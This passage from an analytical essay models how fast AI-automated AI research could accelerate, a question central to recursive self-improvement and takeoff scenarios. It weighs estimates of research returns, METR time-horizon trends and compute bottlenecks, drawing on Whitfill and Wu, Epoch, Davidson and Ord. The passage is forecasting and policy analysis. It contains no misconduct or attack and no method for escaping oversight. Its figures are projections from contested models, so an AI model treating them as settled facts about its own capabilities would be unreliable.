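Matching each efficiency measure with a corresponding measure of growth in research input raises the estimate. Pairing inference efficiency with recent staff growth gives 1.17/0.86 = 1.36. For computer vision, dividing by the slower growth in the number of authors over the period gives about 1.45. If these pairings are right, the baseline of 1.07 is too low.

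Data from 2026 would create a different mismatch, because AI now supplies much of the research labour. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR found capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

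Cotra reasons that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, since growth in training compute provides the rest. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so their labour would have to speed up even more, perhaps tenfold by now. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

Suppose efficiency has been growing at 2.5 times the baseline rate, or 2.3 log points a year. Dividing that by staff growth alone, which is 0.86 log points, gives an r_E of 2.7. But if AI went from doubling researchers' output to multiplying it by ten during the year, research input grew by 0.86 + 1.61, or 2.47 log points, and r_E is only 0.93. Cotra derived the tenfold figure partly from assumptions about how research gets harder, so this is not an independent estimate of returns. The ratio also assumes steady growth, which a sudden jump in AI help would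 violate. Still, a much faster efficiency rate in 2026 would not by itself mean that r_E is above 1.

### What the model leaves out

Compute in this model only runs AI researchers. Tadepalli considers the compute they need for experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, but it affects the simulation only by raising the upper end of the range for past input growth.

The model also never reaches full automation, although the human share of tasks can shrink towards zero. If AI did all the research, the capability condition would no longer apply, and acceleration would depend on efficiency alone. The share of draws with acceleration would rise to 56%, and the efficiency rate's index to about 0.63.

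Tadepalli warns that a different model would be needed for that situation. This model would treat AI with better research taste than any person only as more efficient at choosing experiments. Falling prices for a fixed score on science questions would hardly reflect this improvement, so the measured efficiency rate could leave out what drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model.

### Faster time horizons

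Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days). The table shows the capability returns implied by this estimate and METR's earlier ones, with the other inputs at their baselines.

| Time-horizon trend | Doubling time (days) | r_C |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 | 2.3 |
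| Since 2023, older task set | 165 | 2.7 |
| Since 2023, updated task set (baseline) | 131 | 3.45 |
| November 2026 estimate | 110 | 4.1 |
| Since 2024, updated task set | 89 | 5.1 |

All of these are well above 1. At the baseline, the capability condition would fail only if the doubling time exceeded 15 months. In the simulation, the November estimate would raise the share of draws that meet this condition from 85% to about 90%, and the share with acceleration from 49% to about 52%. No improvement in time horizons could raise the share with acceleration above 56%, because the efficiency condition fails in the other 44% of draws.

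Finding that horizons are growing 20% faster could even lower the estimated chance of acceleration. If they are growing faster because AI help has made research input grow 20% faster, the capability returns stay at 3.45, but the efficiency returns fall to 0.89 unless efficiency growth has sped up too.

The growth rate looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, METR may have recruited stronger people for harder tasks, which could distort the trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises the broader objection that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would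 leave the capability returns unchanged, since they depend only on growth. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

Equal percentage increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nearly half of the growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 fell within that easy range. However, horizons kept growing quickly beyond it. In METR's data, they rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, released nine months later, doubling about every 113 days.

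The weakest part of the capability estimate is the step from task length to the share of research AI can do. The baseline k comes from 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, longer than any task in that sample. If the fitted curve still held at that length, AI could already do about 94% of research work. Yet when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

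Longer time horizons may not bring AI closer to doing tasks that need this kind of judgement. If people always had to do 20% of research, output at the baseline σ could never exceed about 60 times the human-only level. With 5% left to people, the limit would be about 2,200 times. Neither case meets Tadepalli's definition of self-sustaining acceleration, but both allow a very fast takeoff before the human tasks stop it.

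## Can compute bottlenecks matter more than either uncertainty?

A shortage of compute for experiments might hold back a takeoff even if AI could do every human research task. Tadepalli's ranking of inputs doesn't cover this risk.

The main question is whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. With plenty of labour, a company could design its experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test the ideas, which takes a lot of compute.

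### Three conditions for explosive growth

Whitfill and Wu use the same law of motion as Forethought, dS/dt = aR^λ S^(1−β), but they combine labour and compute more flexibly:

R = (γC^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

L = H + SI/c

C is experiment compute and γ is its weight. The elasticity σ now describes substitution between labour and compute, not between research tasks as it did for Tadepalli. Labour, L, consists of H human researchers plus as many AI copies as the company can run. I is the compute for running the copies, and c is the compute one copy needs at the starting level of software. When σ is 1, the first equation reduces to Forethought's formula.

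With compute and human staff fixed, the condition for explosive growth depends on σ. The last column applies each condition to Forethought's central values (λ = 0.6, β = 0.25, γ = 0.5).

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition | Forethought's values |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ/β > 1 | 2.4, so growth explodes |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)λ/β > 1 | 1.2, so growth explodes |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | 0.25, so growth slows in the end |

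If σ is above 1, research can eventually progress with almost no extra compute, provided labour is abundant enough. If σ is below 1, compute sets a ceiling on research input, and progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

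### A ceiling on the speed-up

Suppose σ is 0.7, labour and compute start with equal weight, and automation increases labour 900-fold, as in Forethought's simulation. Research input then grows by a factor of

(0.5 + 0.5 × 900^(−0.43))^(−2.33) = 4.5

Infinite labour would raise research input only 5-fold. With λ at 0.6, progress immediately becomes 2.5 times as fast, and more labour could never raise that above 2.6 times.

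The initial jump uses up nearly all the benefit of extra labour. When software next doubles, the additional AI researchers speed up progress by about 2%, but the growing difficulty of research slows it by 16%. A shorter doubling time for efficiency doesn't change this balance. If it also implies that r is 2.4 instead of 1.2, growing difficulty still slows progress by 8% per doubling. For progress to accelerate even at the start, r would have to be almost 10. (Here r is the value that a modeller would calculate by assuming that σ is 1.)

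The next table applies the same calculation to other elasticities. It starts from a recent doubling time of 3 months and leaves out effective limits and training time. In the last column, the doubling time is 1.5 months and r is 2.4.

| σ | Initial speed-up | Million-fold improvement | With the efficiency rate and r doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 30 | 2 weeks | 5 days |
| 1 | 7.7 | 5.7 months | 1.6 months |
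| 0.89 | 5.1 | 33 months | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 16 years | 2.5 years |
| 0 | 1 | 41 years | 6.4 years |

Lowering the elasticity σ from 1 to 0.7 makes the takeoff 33 times as long, while halving both the efficiency rate and r, with σ at 1, makes it 14 times as long. So a modest change in the elasticity can matter more than large errors in the other two inputs.

But the efficiency rate still matters when compute is a bottleneck. At a σ of 0.7, doubling both the rate and r shortens the takeoff from 16 years to 2.5, a larger proportional change than at a σ of 1. Progress still slows throughout, but it starts faster and slows less. If σ is only a little below 1, progress can accelerate for a while. In the last column, at a σ of 0.89, it accelerates for the first six doublings.

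### Two conflicting estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the relative price of compute falls by 1%, a company that minimises its costs should raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ percent.

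Using total research compute, they estimate a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute easy to substitute.

Their other version counts the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace these experiments with labour. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

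| Variation | σ with total research compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only data since 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold. The 0.89 estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so it is also compatible with 1. How one measures the price of compute could therefore determine whether the more optimistic version of the model predicts an explosion.

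The data on research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote a year later, cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias their results if the true ratio were constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time. Assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments, so the data can't show how companies respond to having more or fewer. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

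The later paper calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Would acceleration end within a factor of ten?

Before Whitfill and Wu's estimates appeared, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the sceptical case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They note that, among the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though they admit it doesn't show how easily labour could replace experiments. They add that software libraries and AI coding tools have automated much of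 the programming in research without causing an explosion of progress.

They borrow a figure for the elasticity from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing, which found 0.7. They argue that a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

This claim holds under Forethought's central values. If AI labour starts at the level of the human staff and grows from there, acceleration ends after a 2.2-fold improvement. With an r of 2.4, acceleration would continue until about a 23-fold improvement, so the claim depends on returns to research as well as on σ. Erdil and Barnett concede that their evidence is poor and that the elasticity in AI research could be 1 or more.

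Davidson, whose summary of the debate Whitfill and Wu cite, objects to extrapolating so far. Economists estimate elasticities from fairly modest changes in the ratio of inputs, whereas automation could increase research labour 900-fold at once. If the elasticity stayed at 0.7, an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could raise research input only fivefold. Davidson thinks they could do better by reorganising the whole research process around scarce compute, running smaller experiments and choosing them more carefully. The AI Futures Model allows for some of this through research taste.

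The same objection applies to Whitfill and Wu's data. Compute per researcher rose over the period they studied, but in a takeoff it would fall abruptly to a level far below anything they observed.

Davidson also points out that algorithms have kept improving even though companies probably can't run many more frontier-scale experiments than before. I think this is his best reply, because it changes what the pessimistic estimate implies. If σ is zero and the number of these experiments has stayed constant, research input hasn't grown. Steady progress then means that improvements haven't become harder to find, so β is zero rather than 0.25. After automation, software would keep improving at its old pace, so the length of takeoff would depend only on the doubling time, and a million-fold improvement would take 5 years instead of 41.

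Lowering σ without re-estimating β can therefore exaggerate the bottleneck. Similarly, changing the efficiency rate without re-estimating r can understate the effect of that rate.

### Measuring the feedback directly

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes avoiding the substitution problem by measuring how much more research a company does when its AI becomes more capable. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

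A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this index. The paper assumes that efficiency and research input have both been tripling each year, so r is 1. Progress then accelerates by itself if a 4.5-point gain more than doubles research input, which means raising it by more than about 15% per point. Anthropic engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. If this gain came from the 16 points of improvement between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, each point raised productivity by about 9%, well below the threshold. The paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

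This result is sensitive to the efficiency rate. The paper cites another estimate of a tenfold gain each year for software as a whole. If research input still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below the estimated 9%. Research input may also have grown faster than that, which would push the threshold back up. The paper lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among its biggest unknowns. We would therefore still need to know the efficiency rate even if measuring the feedback directly removed the need to know σ.

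### What past returns can't reveal

Ord argues that measuring returns over a limited range cannot show whether an explosion will happen. Growth towards infinity depends on the whole relationship between AI's capability and its rate of improvement, including at levels nobody has reached. Forecasters usually assume this relationship is a power law, which lets them extend today's r indefinitely.

In Whitfill and Wu's equation, an r of 1.2 today is compatible with a σ of either 1 or 0.7. If σ is 1, acceleration continues until software nears its limits, but if σ is 0.7, it ends almost immediately. More precise data on efficiency and staff wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Ord suggests also looking at how returns have been changing.

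Ord treats the generation time of the feedback loop as the key quantity. He expects progress to accelerate while automation shortens the loop, settle into fast exponential growth once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. If the shortest possible loop takes a month and each loop doubles efficiency, then 20 doublings at that minimum take 20 months, whatever the doubling time was before automation. In that phase, the length of takeoff depends on the minimum generation time and the gain from each loop. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

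He also warns against treating acceleration as the only danger. A constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### If compute can grow

The bottleneck is most severe when compute is fixed, but AI could also help produce more of it. Forethought puts the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips.

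*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model. Research in one field can make research in other fields more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns, so software doesn't have to pass the threshold alone. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.8, where 1 is the threshold, would die away by itself, but economic feedback with a strength of 0.3 would bring the total to 1.1.

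In their simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The speed of automation outside software research could then matter more than whether r for software is slightly above or below 1.

Growth in compute also makes the measured efficiency rate less important. In the earlier example with a σ of 0.7, a million-fold improvement took 16 years with fixed compute. The same improvement would take about three and a half years if experiment compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives for AI chips worldwide. Halving the doubling time of efficiency, with r unchanged, would shorten this by only about a quarter, because the supply of new chips would still limit research. But if progress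 depends on frontier-scale experiments and companies use the new chips to train ever larger models, the number of experiments might not rise at all.
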